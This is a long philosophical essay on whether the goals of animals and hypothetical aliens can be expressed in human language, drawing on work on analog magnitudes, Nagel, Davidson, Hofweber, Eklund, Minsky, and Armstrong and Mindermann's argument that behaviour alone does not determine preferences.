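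The main evidence for this format is that comparisons of quantity follow Weber's law, which says that how easily two quantities can be told apart depends on their ratio. Telling 8 from 10 is as hard as telling 80 from 100, because both ratios are 4 to 5, although the differences are 2 and 20. Clarke and Beck add, in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, that 8 and 10 are easier to tell apart than 10 and 12, even though each pair differs by two, and that 10 is as easy to tell from 5 as from 20.

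A common model explains this by random variation. When an animal sees *n* items, its inner estimate varies from one occasion to the next around an average of *n*, with a standard deviation of *w* times *n*, where *w* measures how imprecise the animal is. The animal chooses whichever pile gives the larger estimate. Its chance of correctly choosing the larger of two piles, *a* and *b*, is then

Φ( |*a* − *b*| / (*w* √(*a*² + *b*²)) ),

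where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying both piles by ten leaves the answer unchanged because the tens cancel. If *w* is 0.2, the animal chooses correctly about 78 per cent of the time with 8 and 10, and equally often with 80 and 100. With 10 and 12 its accuracy falls to about 74 per cent, and with 5 and 10 it rises to about 99 per cent.

Clarke and Beck describe brain recordings consistent with this view. Some neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex respond most strongly to seven items but often fire for six or eight as well, and this imprecision grows as the numbers get larger. *Numerical Representation for Action in Crows Obeys the Weber-Fechner Law* (Kirschhock and Nieder, 2023) reports a similar pattern in two carrion crows trained to judge numbers from one to five. The numerical representations behind the birds' actions followed the closely related Weber–Fechner law.

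These states could also form part of a desire. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, argues that analog magnitudes can play a belief-like role by representing how things are and a desire-like role by encoding how valuable each option is. His example is the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre to find nectar. If it returns to a flower too soon, the flower will be empty, but if it waits too long, a competitor may get there first. The bird therefore needs to multiply the rate at which a flower refills by the time since it was last emptied. A flower that refills at two units an hour holds six units after three hours, while one that refills at one unit an hour holds five after five hours, so the first is the better choice if everything else is equal.

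In an experiment with artificial flowers, hummingbirds timed their visits as they would if they were doing this calculation. The timing alone doesn't show that the birds multiply anything, since they might have learned a suitable wait for each flower. But Beck argues that the whole process could run on analog magnitudes. If it does, the bird has a goal and a way of choosing how to reach it, though nothing in its head resembles the sentence "I want the nectar from that flower."

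### Thoughts that do not recombine

Philosophers have a more formal test of whether a thought resembles a sentence. Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. This generality constraint makes precise the idea that the parts of a thought recombine freely. *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (Beck 2011) discusses it as a requirement on mental states with conceptual content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beck has used pigeons' comparisons of quantities to argue that some mental content is nonconceptual.

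Suppose a pigeon can easily tell 10 pecks from 20, and 11 from 22. A person who understands "ten is fewer than twenty" and "eleven is fewer than twenty-two" can also understand "ten is fewer than eleven". The pigeon may be unable to tell 10 from 11, even though it can represent both quantities and represent one quantity as smaller than another. If so, the parts of its thought do not recombine as words do, and describing its thought with the sentence "ten is fewer than twenty" overstates how general its abilities are.

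This example is less clear-cut than it seems because, as Clarke and Beck point out, there is no sharp point at which two quantities become too close to tell apart. Even 999 and 1,000 might be distinguishable at better than chance, given enough trials. In the model above, the pigeon would compare 10 and 11 correctly roughly 63 per cent of the time, and 999 and 1,000 roughly 50.1 per cent. So perhaps it can think that ten is fewer than eleven, but only unreliably, much as a person can lose track of a very long sentence while understanding every word. Beck could reply that the person's trouble comes from limited memory, which pencil and paper would fix, whereas the pigeon's comes from the way it represents quantities.

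A pigeon that fails the test may still have concepts. Danón accepts that animals seem to fall short of the strongest versions of the constraint, but prefers to say that a creature has some kind of concepts if it comes close enough to meeting it. The pigeon can prefer one pile to another whichever definition is right.

### What a pigeon wants from the larger pile

Suppose a pigeon usually walks to a pile of ten grains and ignores a pile of eight. "It wants ten grains" is too specific, since the pigeon would presumably be just as happy with eleven. "It wants more grain" is better, but it could mean more grains, a greater weight or a wider spread on the ground. An experimenter can test which of these matters by, for example, offering the pigeon a choice between many small grains and a few large ones.

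Clarke and Beck show why such controls matter. Plotnik and colleagues offered elephants two buckets of sunflower seeds with perforated lids, so they could smell the seeds but not see them. The elephants generally chose the bucket with more seeds, and their accuracy followed Weber's law. The researchers took this as evidence that elephants have a number sense, but the fuller bucket presumably also smelled stronger, and the elephants might have followed the smell. English can express both explanations, and better controls could decide between them.

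Controlled experiments may show that the pigeon wants the pile with more grains. Beck could still say that this sentence doesn't express the pigeon's thought, because the pigeon represents the piles in a different format. Clarke and Beck's later account makes this difference less troubling by distinguishing what a state represents from how it represents it. An analog watch and a digital watch both represent the time, and the sense of taste plausibly represents sodium chloride, though only as something salty. In the same way, they argue, the number sense represents ordinary numbers, but imprecisely. They think it represents fractions such as 3.5, but not irrational numbers such as √2.

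This is compatible with Beck's 2013 argument, because Clarke and Beck agree that a state's format affects how it represents things. But it limits what English leaves out, because the sentence can be about the same quantity as the pigeon's desire, and then it correctly states what the pigeon wants.

Some philosophers deny that the number sense represents numbers. Tyler Burge suggested that it represents "pure magnitudes", a more general kind of quantity from ancient Greek mathematics that covers both counted amounts, such as a number of shoes, and continuous ones, such as a length. Clarke and Beck object that counting shoes requires settling whether one item is a shoe or a pair, whereas weighing them does not. The number sense seems to depend on how items are divided up in this way, since people judge that a display contains fewer dots when thin lines join some of them into pairs. *Representation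 of pure magnitudes in ANS* (2021) defends Burge's view, partly on the grounds that it gives a simpler explanation. If Burge's view is correct, "more grains" slightly misdescribes what the pigeon wants, but people could correct the description, since they already have the idea of a pure magnitude.

A theorist can also describe how the pigeon represents the piles. The formula above gives the precision of the pigeon's estimates and predicts how often the bird will choose ten grains over eight. Beck would probably compare this to the list of coloured patches, which records the painting's surface without translating the painting. That seems fair if the aim is translation. But to know the pigeon's motive, we need to know what would satisfy it and what the pigeon would give up to get that, and a description can supply both.

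A person who knows exactly which pile the pigeon wants may still have little idea how the two piles look to the pigeon. Clarke and Beck borrow a similar example from Christopher Peacocke, who noted that someone can know a piano's length in feet and inches, look straight at a wall, and still not know whether the piano will fit along it. The gap in understanding the pigeon is real, but it concerns the pigeon's point of view rather than its goal.

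### Maps and family trees

Other formats are also unlike sentences, but their parts recombine more readily than analog magnitudes do. The same symbols can appear on a map in new arrangements, so anyone who can draw a waterhole north of an oak can also draw the oak north of the waterhole. An animal with a map-like representation of its surroundings could therefore think systematically about where things are and plan a route it had never taken.

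According to Beck, Elisabeth Camp suggests a related format for social knowledge, in which monkeys use branching structures like family trees to track who dominates whom. If one monkey is above a second and the second is above a third, the tree places the first above the third. A monkey could use such a tree to work out whom to avoid without forming anything like a sentence.

These formats have limits that sentences do not. Danón cites Camp's view that they cannot express "all" or "some", and other philosophers' view that they cannot express "not". A blank space on a map may mean that there is no waterhole there, or only that the mapmaker didn't know of one. Danón warns that describing animals in sentences can make people forget these limits. A chimpanzee may think that another is its superior without being able to think that the other is *not* its superior. A dog that recognises another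 dog's anger may be responding to a whole pattern of posture, sound and smell, and may have no separate idea of anger that it could apply to a different creature.

The same caution applies to wants. "The monkey wants to be near its mother" may be true, but someone who understands that sentence can also understand wanting not to be near her, or wanting to be near someone, no matter who. If the monkey's goal is a position on something like a map, the monkey may be incapable of either want, and the sentence would mislead by implying otherwise.

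A sentence can also be too imprecise to identify the exact spot an animal is heading for. But people aren't limited to sentences. An observer who has worked out where the spot is can mark it on a map of their own.

### Wants that speakers cannot put into words

People who share a language also have trouble putting some of their wants into words. In *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, Levinson and Majid suggest that smells are harder to describe in English than colours, though they note that much of the data needed to compare the senses is missing. The English word "blue" names a colour regardless of which object has it. Smell words such as "stinky" and "fragrant" mainly show whether the speaker likes the smell, and "smells like a rose" names a typical source. A woman who wants the scent her grandmother used to wear may be unable to describe it to a shop assistant.

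Levinson and Majid distinguish what a language can code from what its speakers can convey. A language codes a sensation if it has an expression that is true exactly when that sensation occurs. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue. A speaker might instead say that something looks like the shallow sea over sand, or hold up a purple fruit and say that the thing looks a bit like this. The listener then has to guess how shallow the sea is, or whether the speaker means the fruit's colour or its shape. A speaker who wants blue cloth can probably make this understood, but is more likely to be misunderstood than an English speaker.

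Yélî Dnye has no word for blue, but English does, so Levinson and Majid call the colour only weakly ineffable in Yélî Dnye. They also cite a report that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no words for numbers or colours, and that its speakers therefore cannot say "seven red tins". One language may have words that another lacks, and speakers can add new words to their own. For this reason, John Searle held that people can in principle say anything they can think, even if their present language is not rich enough.

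Levinson and Majid discuss Nietzsche's argument that every leaf is different, so the word "leaf" ignores countless details that distinguish one from another. No finite vocabulary could capture them all at once. Levinson and Majid think this is a practical limit of any language, but perhaps not a limit in principle, since speakers can always add words and build longer descriptions. Until they do, someone who wants a particular leaf can point to it.

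Levinson and Majid reserve the term "strong ineffability" for sensations that no language can express. They deliberately limit even this category to things people can think about.

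## Arguments about goals beyond all human concepts

Some philosophers argue that there are things people could never think about, however much time, vocabulary or help they had. If a creature wanted one of these things, its goal would be inexpressible in the strongest sense.

These philosophers mostly discuss facts, so applying their arguments to goals takes a further step. A desire is for some state of affairs, and if humans cannot think of that state of affairs, they cannot understand what the desire is for. But the existence of facts that humans cannot think of does not establish that there are such goals, because some other creature must also be able to represent the state of affairs and want it.

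### How a want feels and what it is for

In his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Thomas Nagel argued that people cannot know what it is like to be a bat. Bats perceive mainly by echolocation, using the echoes of their high-pitched calls to tell where things are and how they are moving. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but this is imagining what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel supposed that bats feel some version of hunger, fear and lust, each with a character that humans cannot conceive. He concluded that there are facts that no human language can state.

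His argument is about how a want feels, which is separate from what the want is for. A bat chasing a moth wants to catch it. A biologist can describe that goal and test whether a tossed pebble would satisfy the bat instead. The bat's hunger may feel unlike anything in human life, but eating enough moths still ends it.

A creature's goal is harder to separate from its experience when it wants the experience for its own sake. If a bat kept returning to one wall because it liked the echo, its goal would be an experience that no human could have. People could still work out which echo it liked and what changes to the wall would spoil it. They would understand the bat about as well as a man deaf from birth understands concertgoers, since he can buy them the right tickets without knowing what the music sounds like.

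### Minds that stop at nine

Nagel's later argument, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), does not depend on experience. Edward examines it in detail in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009). Nagel's target is the view that humans could possibly conceive of everything there is, with "possibly" taken in a broad sense. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but could learn to, so snow counts as possibly conceivable. The view rules out only things that a mind would have to be dramatically better than ours to conceive of.

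Nagel considers people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old, who can never be taught to conceive of some things that ordinary adults can. There might be beings as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people. Nagel also imagines one of these people taking up philosophy and wondering whether there are things that people like him could never understand. There are such things, so it would be odd to tell him that the idea makes no sense.

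The argument might apply to goals as follows. This man has a sister who is trying to prove a theorem about infinite sets. He can see that she works on it every day and that setbacks upset her, and he can say that she wants to finish her sums. But he cannot understand what would count as success. His sister might be equally unable to understand an alien's ambition.

The analogy shows that some minds have limits they cannot overcome, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary adults have limits of the same kind. An opponent could reply that there may be a threshold beyond which a mind can learn any concept, given enough time and memory. Computers are a partial precedent, because even a simple general-purpose machine can run any program with enough time and memory. Nobody knows whether human minds can learn any concept in the same way.

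### Davidson on untranslatable languages

If an alien's goals were wholly beyond us, it is unclear what reason we would have to think it had any. Davidson (1974) raises a similar problem about languages in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, where he argues against the idea that two groups could have concepts so different that neither could translate the other's language. He points out that the usual examples are much less extreme. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi contained a metaphysics too alien to match up with English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

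Davidson thinks that nothing untranslatable counts as a language, but he wants to reach this conclusion by argument rather than decree it. Someone who asserts, for example, that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present herself as believing it. It seems unlikely that anyone could attribute such a specific belief and intention to her without being able to translate her words. So if nobody can translate any of the sounds an alien makes, people have little reason to regard the sounds as speech or to attribute complex beliefs and desires to the alien.

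An interpreter would not solve the problem. Davidson imagines that English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how the English speakers would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian seemed to say so, they would have to wonder whether they had translated that statement correctly.

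Davidson has a more ambitious reply to a critic who accepts all this but insists that the alien has goals nobody can detect. He claims that we do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true independently of translation, and he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth. An English speaker can say that the French sentence "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates the French. With an untranslatable sentence, there would be nothing to put after "if and only if". Anyone trying to say what would satisfy an untranslatable desire would face the same difficulty.

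Davidson's case is strongest against a being that is completely unintelligible. It is much easier to imagine an alien that plainly wants food, shelter and company, and also one thing that nobody can make out. For cases where translation fails only partially, Davidson argued that people can identify a difference only against a background of agreement, and that nothing then determines whether the speaker has different concepts or just different beliefs. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. One baffling goal in an otherwise familiar creature is not that radical a difference, so it seems compatible with much of what he says.

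### Whether Davidson is an idealist

Nagel replied that Davidson's position is a form of idealism, because it limits what exists to what humans could think about. He argued that general ideas such as existence and truth apply to things that people's more specific concepts do not cover. In his example, a philosopher with the mind of a nine-year-old understands the claim that there are truths he cannot grasp, although he cannot say what any of them are.

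Edward finds this reply incomplete. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in things beyond human conception, but he never discusses the appeal to Tarski that led Davidson to depart from this view. Other philosophers have accepted the charge of idealism, but Edward rejects it with the example of a child watching a game of chess. One player resigns because the other can force checkmate in four moves. The child knows the rules and every word in the explanation, but cannot follow it, even when the players demonstrate on the board. So a person may be unable to understand a truth that their language can express. Davidson could therefore allow that superior beings know truths that humans will never grasp, provided that human languages can express those truths.

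Similarly, an English description of an alien's goal might use only familiar words and still be impossible for any human to follow. But this may not be the extreme case Nagel had in mind. In a later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward says the explanations are too long for the child to follow. If length is the only obstacle, the alien's goal is beyond people only in practice, like Hofweber's grains of sand.

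### The talking lion

Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* that "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him" suggests a different obstacle. Philosophers disagree about what the remark means.

Ellis (2024), in *If an alien could talk, could we understand it?*, takes Wittgenstein to mean that people understand one another because they share experiences and points of view. On this reading, a lion that uttered English words could not mean by them what people mean, because its experiences and point of view are too different. Ellis thinks it is logically possible for humans to understand an alien's language, but the two species' forms of life, roughly the shared activities and reactions that give words their use, might differ too much. Unless something like evolution had made their forms of life similar, mutual understanding would take a great deal of luck.

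The context of the remark suggests another interpretation. Just before it, Wittgenstein describes visitors to a country with entirely strange traditions, who may have mastered the language but still don't understand the people. In the same way, people might translate everything the lion said and still not understand why it said it.

Daniel Dennett disagreed with the remark itself in *Kinds of Minds*. He thought people would understand a talking lion perfectly well but would learn little from it about ordinary lions, because language would have made its mind so different from theirs.

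The visitors' problem can also arise with goals. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe discusses someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, though not for any purpose. Everyone knows what would satisfy him, but they can't see what he finds desirable about it. An alien's ultimate goal might likewise be easy to state but hard to sympathise with, which would make it puzzling but not beyond human concepts.

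### Four arguments for facts beyond human thought

Hofweber gives four arguments that some facts are beyond human thought, even with unlimited time and memory. The first is that human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, including ones people needed to eat or avoid, so it would be surprising if they could represent everything. The world of the very small is already quite unlike the one they evolved in. But physicists can represent much of it, so the problems that shaped human minds do not determine exactly where their limits are. The argument applies fairly well to goals too, since an alien that evolved among very different things to seek and avoid might have very different concepts of what is worth pursuing.

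The second argument is an analogy, which Hofweber credits partly to Nagel: a honeybee can't represent the Greek economic crisis, and humans may likewise be unable to represent facts that a far superior alien could. He adds that it doesn't matter whether such aliens exist, since the facts would be there anyway. It does matter for goals, because without the aliens nobody would want those facts to obtain. Humans meeting a superior alien would also be more like Nagel's nine-year-old than like the bee, because the boy can at least say that his sister wants something he doesn't understand.

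The third argument relies on the mathematics of infinite sets. A language has finitely many basic words and finitely many ways of combining them, and every sentence has a finite length. Its sentences can therefore be put in a numbered list, which makes them *countable*. The real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, are not countable, because any such list leaves some out. For each real number there is the fact that it is a real number, so there are more facts than sentences. This argument does little to show that aliens have goals beyond human thought, because an alien whose language also had a finite vocabulary would face the same limit.

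The fourth argument is that what exists and what humans can represent are two different things, so if they coincided exactly, there should be an explanation. Luck is not a satisfying one, and the idealist explanation that reality depends on human minds is hard to square with electrons existing long before people did. Without a better explanation, it is reasonable to expect that the two do not coincide. Like the argument from infinite sets, this gives no reason to think that any creature can represent what humans cannot.

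### What an alien teacher could supply

Hofweber's imagined being that has mastered a human language, but still cannot communicate something it can think, provides what he calls the incommunicability test.

Many apparent limits fail this test. Some objects may be so distant that nothing from them can reach Earth, and perhaps nobody can think about a particular one unaided. But an alien could give people its name for such an object, and they could use it just as they talk about Socrates because earlier speakers passed his name down. An alien might supply a predicate in the same way. Hofweber invents "is wallereanesfsa" as an example, and suggests that it might let people represent the property without understanding it.

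If humans can always borrow names, however, they can trivially state everything. An alien could name an entire fact "Bob", and people could then assert that Bob is true. Hofweber thinks this is too easy, so he lets people borrow names for objects but not for facts or propositions.

That leaves structure as the most serious obstacle. "The apple is red" attributes a property to an object, but "the apple fell because the branch broke" has a different structure, which depends on the connective "because". Human languages happen to have this connective, but Hofweber sees no reason to assume that they have every structure needed to state every fact. An alien could not make up for a missing structure by giving us another name. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that truths with a structure humans cannot represent are not coherent. She suggests that anything ineffable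 about reality would not be a truth, and that people could grasp it only through insight that doesn't involve concepts.

If many facts lie beyond human thought, it is puzzling that people never seem to encounter one. Hofweber explains this with an analogy to whole numbers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so a being limited to these operations would never discover fractions, even though infinitely many lie between any two whole numbers. Human thought may be closed in the same way, so that whenever people can represent an event, they can also represent its causes and its explanation.

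A goal that an alien acts on would be harder to hide than such a fact. If the alien dug a canal to achieve its goal, people could see the canal and would ask why it was there. If human thought were closed in the way Hofweber suggests, they could state the answer. But that answer might be a physical account of the alien's nervous system, which would explain the digging without revealing what the alien wanted.

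### Why Hofweber thinks nothing is ineffable

Hofweber rejects the conclusion of his four arguments because he holds a view he calls internalism, on which "that" clauses do not refer to anything. In "Sue said that it is raining", the clause specifies what Sue said without naming an object. Most philosophers assume instead that these clauses refer to propositions, which exist whether or not anyone can express them. On that assumption, it is natural to expect that humans cannot express some propositions.

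The word "something" seems to cause trouble for this view. If Sue said that it is raining, then she said something, which suggests that there is a thing she said. Hofweber answers that his daughter wants a unicorn, and so wants something, even though there are no unicorns and she has no particular one in mind. He concludes that "something" can be used merely to generalise over the sentences of one's own language. Used this way, "she wants something" means that she wants a unicorn, or she wants an assistant, and so on without end.

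"Everything" has a matching use. On that use, "Humans can express every fact" amounts to an endless conjunction with one clause for each sentence of the speaker's language. Each clause is true because the speaker can express that sentence. The full version also lets people refer to any object, including every real number, which answers the argument from infinite sets. The same reasoning seems to apply to desires. "The alien wants something that no human could express" would mean that it wants the river to rise and no human could express that, or it wants the moon to be full and no human could express that, and so on. Each alternative is false because stating it expresses the want.

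Many readers will suspect that the argument is a trick, and Hofweber discusses this suspicion at length. He grants that aliens might be greatly superior to humans and might have states that play some role similar to having content. But he says that if those states cannot be translated, they do not have content. Whether internalism is true is a largely empirical question about how people use language. Hofweber does not claim to settle it in this paper, but he thinks internalism is true based on his other work.

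Even if Hofweber is right, some state might guide an alien's behaviour with great skill towards results that nobody could make sense of. His view would imply that this state was not a desire whose content humans cannot express. It would still be a motivation in the broad sense, though, and people living near the alien would have much the same reason to worry about it.

### Describing and presenting alien structure

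In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund considers how different a language could be from ours. He mentions a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which people speak a language without nouns. They have no noun for the moon, so they say that it "mooned" above the river. Verbs are a familiar category, though, so Eklund asks whether a language could have expressions with kinds of meaning that no human expression has.

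Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, sets out and criticises the theory in Eklund's 2024 book, *Alien Structure*. Human sentences typically present the world as objects with properties. Alien structure is structure that only an alien language can present. Eklund thinks that people can still describe it, as they do when they say that aliens refer to something that is not an object. To present a structure, a sentence must not only be true of it but also have a form that corresponds to it in the right way. For example, if the letter "A" meant that Socrates is wise, it would be true, but it would not present an object and a property as "Socrates is wise" does.

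Philosophers call one attempt to overcome this limit piggybacking. Suppose angels use the word "flurg". A person can stipulate that "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything. Eklund accepts that "F" might then refer to the same thing as "flurg", but denies that it represents that thing in the same way.

Richardson replies that words have no fixed power to display structure. Someone could decide that the crossbar of "A" stands for Socrates, that the rest of the letter stands for being wise, and that their being joined means that Socrates is wise. "A" would then display the same structure as the sentence. What matters is a map *h* from one set of symbols to another that preserves how they combine:

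*h*(*a* ∗ *b*) = *h*(*a*) ∘ *h*(*b*),

where ∗ is the way of combining symbols in one language and ∘ is the way of combining them in the other. If there is such a map between alien symbols and human ones, the human symbols can display whatever the alien ones do. Where the relevant structure lies in a sentence's underlying logical form, Richardson proposes stipulating that the human term has whatever features of the alien form matter.

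He concedes that he cannot construct the map for logical form, since he would already need to be able to put the alien structure in his own terms. He also accepts that such stipulations may be impossible in practice, and claims only that they are possible in principle. This may be enough against Eklund, but it resembles the borrowing that Hofweber ruled out as too easy, because a person who declares that "F" has the right form has not learned anything about that form.

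Richardson agrees that something would still be missing, and argues that it is a kind of understanding. A person understands an utterance indirectly if they represent the fact that it means such and such, and directly if, on hearing it, they believe or entertain what it says. Richardson thinks humans could understand an alien language indirectly, but that direct understanding might require mental abilities they lack. He thinks this is what makes a language alien. He also allows that some features of reality may be beyond human thought, since arguments about what public words can represent may not apply to what minds can represent.

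### An alien that wants flurg

In one thought experiment, an alien learns fluent English and settles beside a lake. It moves stones, warms patches of water and sometimes undoes a month's work. When its neighbours ask why, it answers that it wants flurg. It spends years trying to explain flurg, then tells them that humans will never understand.

The neighbours can say a lot about this goal. If "flurg" refers to anything, "it wants flurg" is true, and they can use the word too by piggybacking. They can report that it wants flurg more than sleep but less than food. Eklund would say they are describing the goal without presenting it.

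They can also learn to predict what the alien will do. After watching it for some time, they might find that it is satisfied only with lakes that have warm northern water and a white bed. But it is not satisfied with all such lakes, and they cannot see what distinguishes the ones it wants. A creature that understood "and" but not "because" would have the same trouble with a woman who wanted a lamp to go out because she had pressed the switch. Sometimes the bulb would fail just as she pressed it. She would have pressed the switch and the lamp would be out, but she would not have got what she wanted. The creature might memorise enough cases to predict her reactions fairly well without understanding the connection she cared about.

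A good test of whether the neighbours grasp flurg is how they deal with new cases. If they could reliably judge an unfamiliar lake as the alien would, or suggest an easier way to achieve flurg that it had overlooked, it would be hard to say what they had failed to understand about the goal, except perhaps how it feels to want it. Their understanding would be indirect at best if they could only repeat the word and consult their records.

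Failure to explain flurg would not prove that it is beyond all human concepts. The full explanation might be too long, as in Edward's chess example. It might depend on a structure that human thought lacks, as Hofweber's four arguments suggest. Or the word "flurg" might have no content, as an internalist would conclude if it proved untranslatable even in principle. If the alien thought its neighbours could never understand flurg, it could be wrong, as teachers sometimes are about their pupils. The neighbours' best evidence that flurg is a goal at all is that they understand so much else about the alien, which is roughly Davidson's point.

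### Scarcity and shared concepts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that humans and aliens would have many concepts in common. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that they could converse, provided the aliens were motivated to cooperate. He admits that his arguments are weak.

Minsky argues that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so a mind needs the concept of a thing to manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage its time. He also expects intelligent aliens to break hard problems into subgoals, remember how they solved similar problems and plan before filling in the details, because he knows of no comparably powerful alternatives.

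If this is right, it counts against the more extreme kinds of alien structure, at least in minds that evolved. Minsky considers the objection that aliens might see whole scenes at once, without dividing them into objects. He replies that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2<sup>50</sup>) possible combinations. A mind that didn't group some of them together would never encounter the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience.

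His other argument is that some useful ideas have no simple alternatives. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he examined the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that each follow a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a form of counting. Minsky inferred that any mind that develops by trying out simple processes will come across arithmetic long before it finds an alternative.

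Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If someone tries to leave out the number 4 and says that 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once they have made everything else consistent with this change, they have the same numbers under new names. Minsky suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are similarly isolated, but he worked out only the case of arithmetic.

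At most, these arguments show that aliens would share human concepts for pursuing goals. A creature facing scarcity has to count stones and plan its day whether it wants food or flurg, so scarcity doesn't determine what it ultimately wants. There is also no obvious reason why final ends should be as simple as counting. Minsky accepts that his arguments may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. The concerns of more advanced aliens might be unintelligible to humans. Even so, he hopes that people could communicate with them about the space and time they use. The alien's neighbours might therefore agree with it on how much of the lake it could have, and for how long, without learning what flurg is.

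## Experiments that infer what animals want from what they do

A dog that takes meat and leaves bread whenever it has the choice seems to prefer meat. People who study what animals want rely heavily on such inferences because animals cannot answer questions. But a preference affects behaviour only through how the animal chooses, so the inference also depends on an assumption about how the dog chooses.

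### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not fix an agent's preferences, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. They divide the agent into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number, with higher numbers for what the agent values more. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. If π is the complete list of what the agent does in each situation, a planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour when

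*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer sees only the animal's behavior, π. Inferring what the animal wants from this is like trying to work out the first of two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten.

At least three pairs explain the dog's choice:

| Chooser | Value of meat | Value of bread | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chooser, reward *R* | 1 | 0 | Take whatever has the higher value | Meat |
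| Perverse chooser, reward −*R* | −1 | 0 | Take whatever has the lower value | Meat |
| Indifferent chooser | 0 | 0 | Take the meat, whatever the values are | Meat |

The good chooser likes meat, the perverse chooser dislikes it and always picks what it likes least, and the indifferent chooser doesn't care. Watching the dog for longer won't show which kind of chooser it is. Suppose the dog takes bread when it is full of meat. The good chooser's reward function can give 1 to meat when the dog is hungry and 1 to bread when it is full. The perverse chooser's can give −1 in the same places, and the indifferent chooser only needs a longer rule for what to pick. Every possible reward function is compatible with the dog's behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway.

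Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that explains the dog's behaviour also generates it, since running the planner on the reward function gives π. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But the indifferent chooser consists of little more than the behaviour, plus an instruction to ignore all values. It follows that, for some small constant *c*,

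*K*(indifferent pair) ≤ *K*(true pair) + *c*.

The perverse chooser is nearly as simple as the true pair, because putting a minus sign in front of both parts adds at most a few characters to the program. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to conclude that a dog loves meat rather than hates it.

They also conjecture that the true pair is probably more complex than the indifferent one. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a true account of those people would have to record its strength in each case. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Without this assumption, someone could contrive a language that made the true pair the shortest.

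Evolution would not have eliminated the perverse dog, which dislikes what it always seeks, because it behaves exactly like an ordinary dog and would survive just as well. Such a dog is still hard to take seriously, perhaps because "disliking" something one always seeks is only a strange way of describing liking it. This explanation is less convincing when an animal may be making a mistake. A moth that keeps flying into a lamp may want the light, or may be trying to get something else and making a mistake, and anyone trying to help it would need to know which.

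Armstrong and Mindermann write about people, but their argument does not depend on the species. They point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Bermúdez and Dennett rely on one when they assume that an animal generally acts in ways that would get it what it wants.

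### The alien who misread human sincerity

Armstrong later told a story about an alien who studies humans using wrong assumptions. The alien notices that humans say different things in public than in private, and when they are emotional than when they are calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds a good deal of support for this. For example, humans often praise powerful people in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them. She infers that the praise is sincere and that the mockery is some kind of social bonding.

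The humans try to correct her in a calm, private conversation, which is the kind of talk she discounts. She may even calmly agree with them, out of politeness, so it takes them a while to notice they have failed. They then try emotional public speeches, but they have planned these calmly and in private, and the speeches sound odd. The alien concludes, correctly, that such speeches are no more sincere than the calm talk behind them, and adding this rule to her theory makes her harder to correct.

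Readers raised several objections. One said he would trade with aliens or watch how they spent their energy instead of asking about their preferences. Armstrong replied that an alien who studied humans this way might conclude that they don't want to be rich, since they ignore so many chances to make money. The reader answered that you could point out one of these chances to a person, and if they took it, they probably just hadn't noticed it before. Similarly, ants like sugar, but nobody expects every ant for miles around to head for a spill. Armstrong agreed that an observer has to consider what a creature knows, but he worried about how many assumptions this would require. The observer has to distinguish a creature that doesn't know about an opportunity from one that doesn't care about it, and both from one that can't plan far enough ahead.

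Another suggestion was that the alien find something people have a motive to lie about and check whether their public or private statements about it are more accurate. This would help with statements of fact, but it is less clear how she could check a statement about what someone wants, because there may be nothing to compare it with except more behaviour. Some readers also doubted that she was wrong, since people sometimes say in anger what they otherwise hold back.

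The most ambitious objection was that a complete simulation of someone's brain must contain their preferences, because the person knows their own preferences. Armstrong answered that preferences are an interpretation of a system, which even a simulation of every particle would not provide. He left open whether an observer would need a few key assumptions or a great many to interpret the system.

### Spoiling the reward

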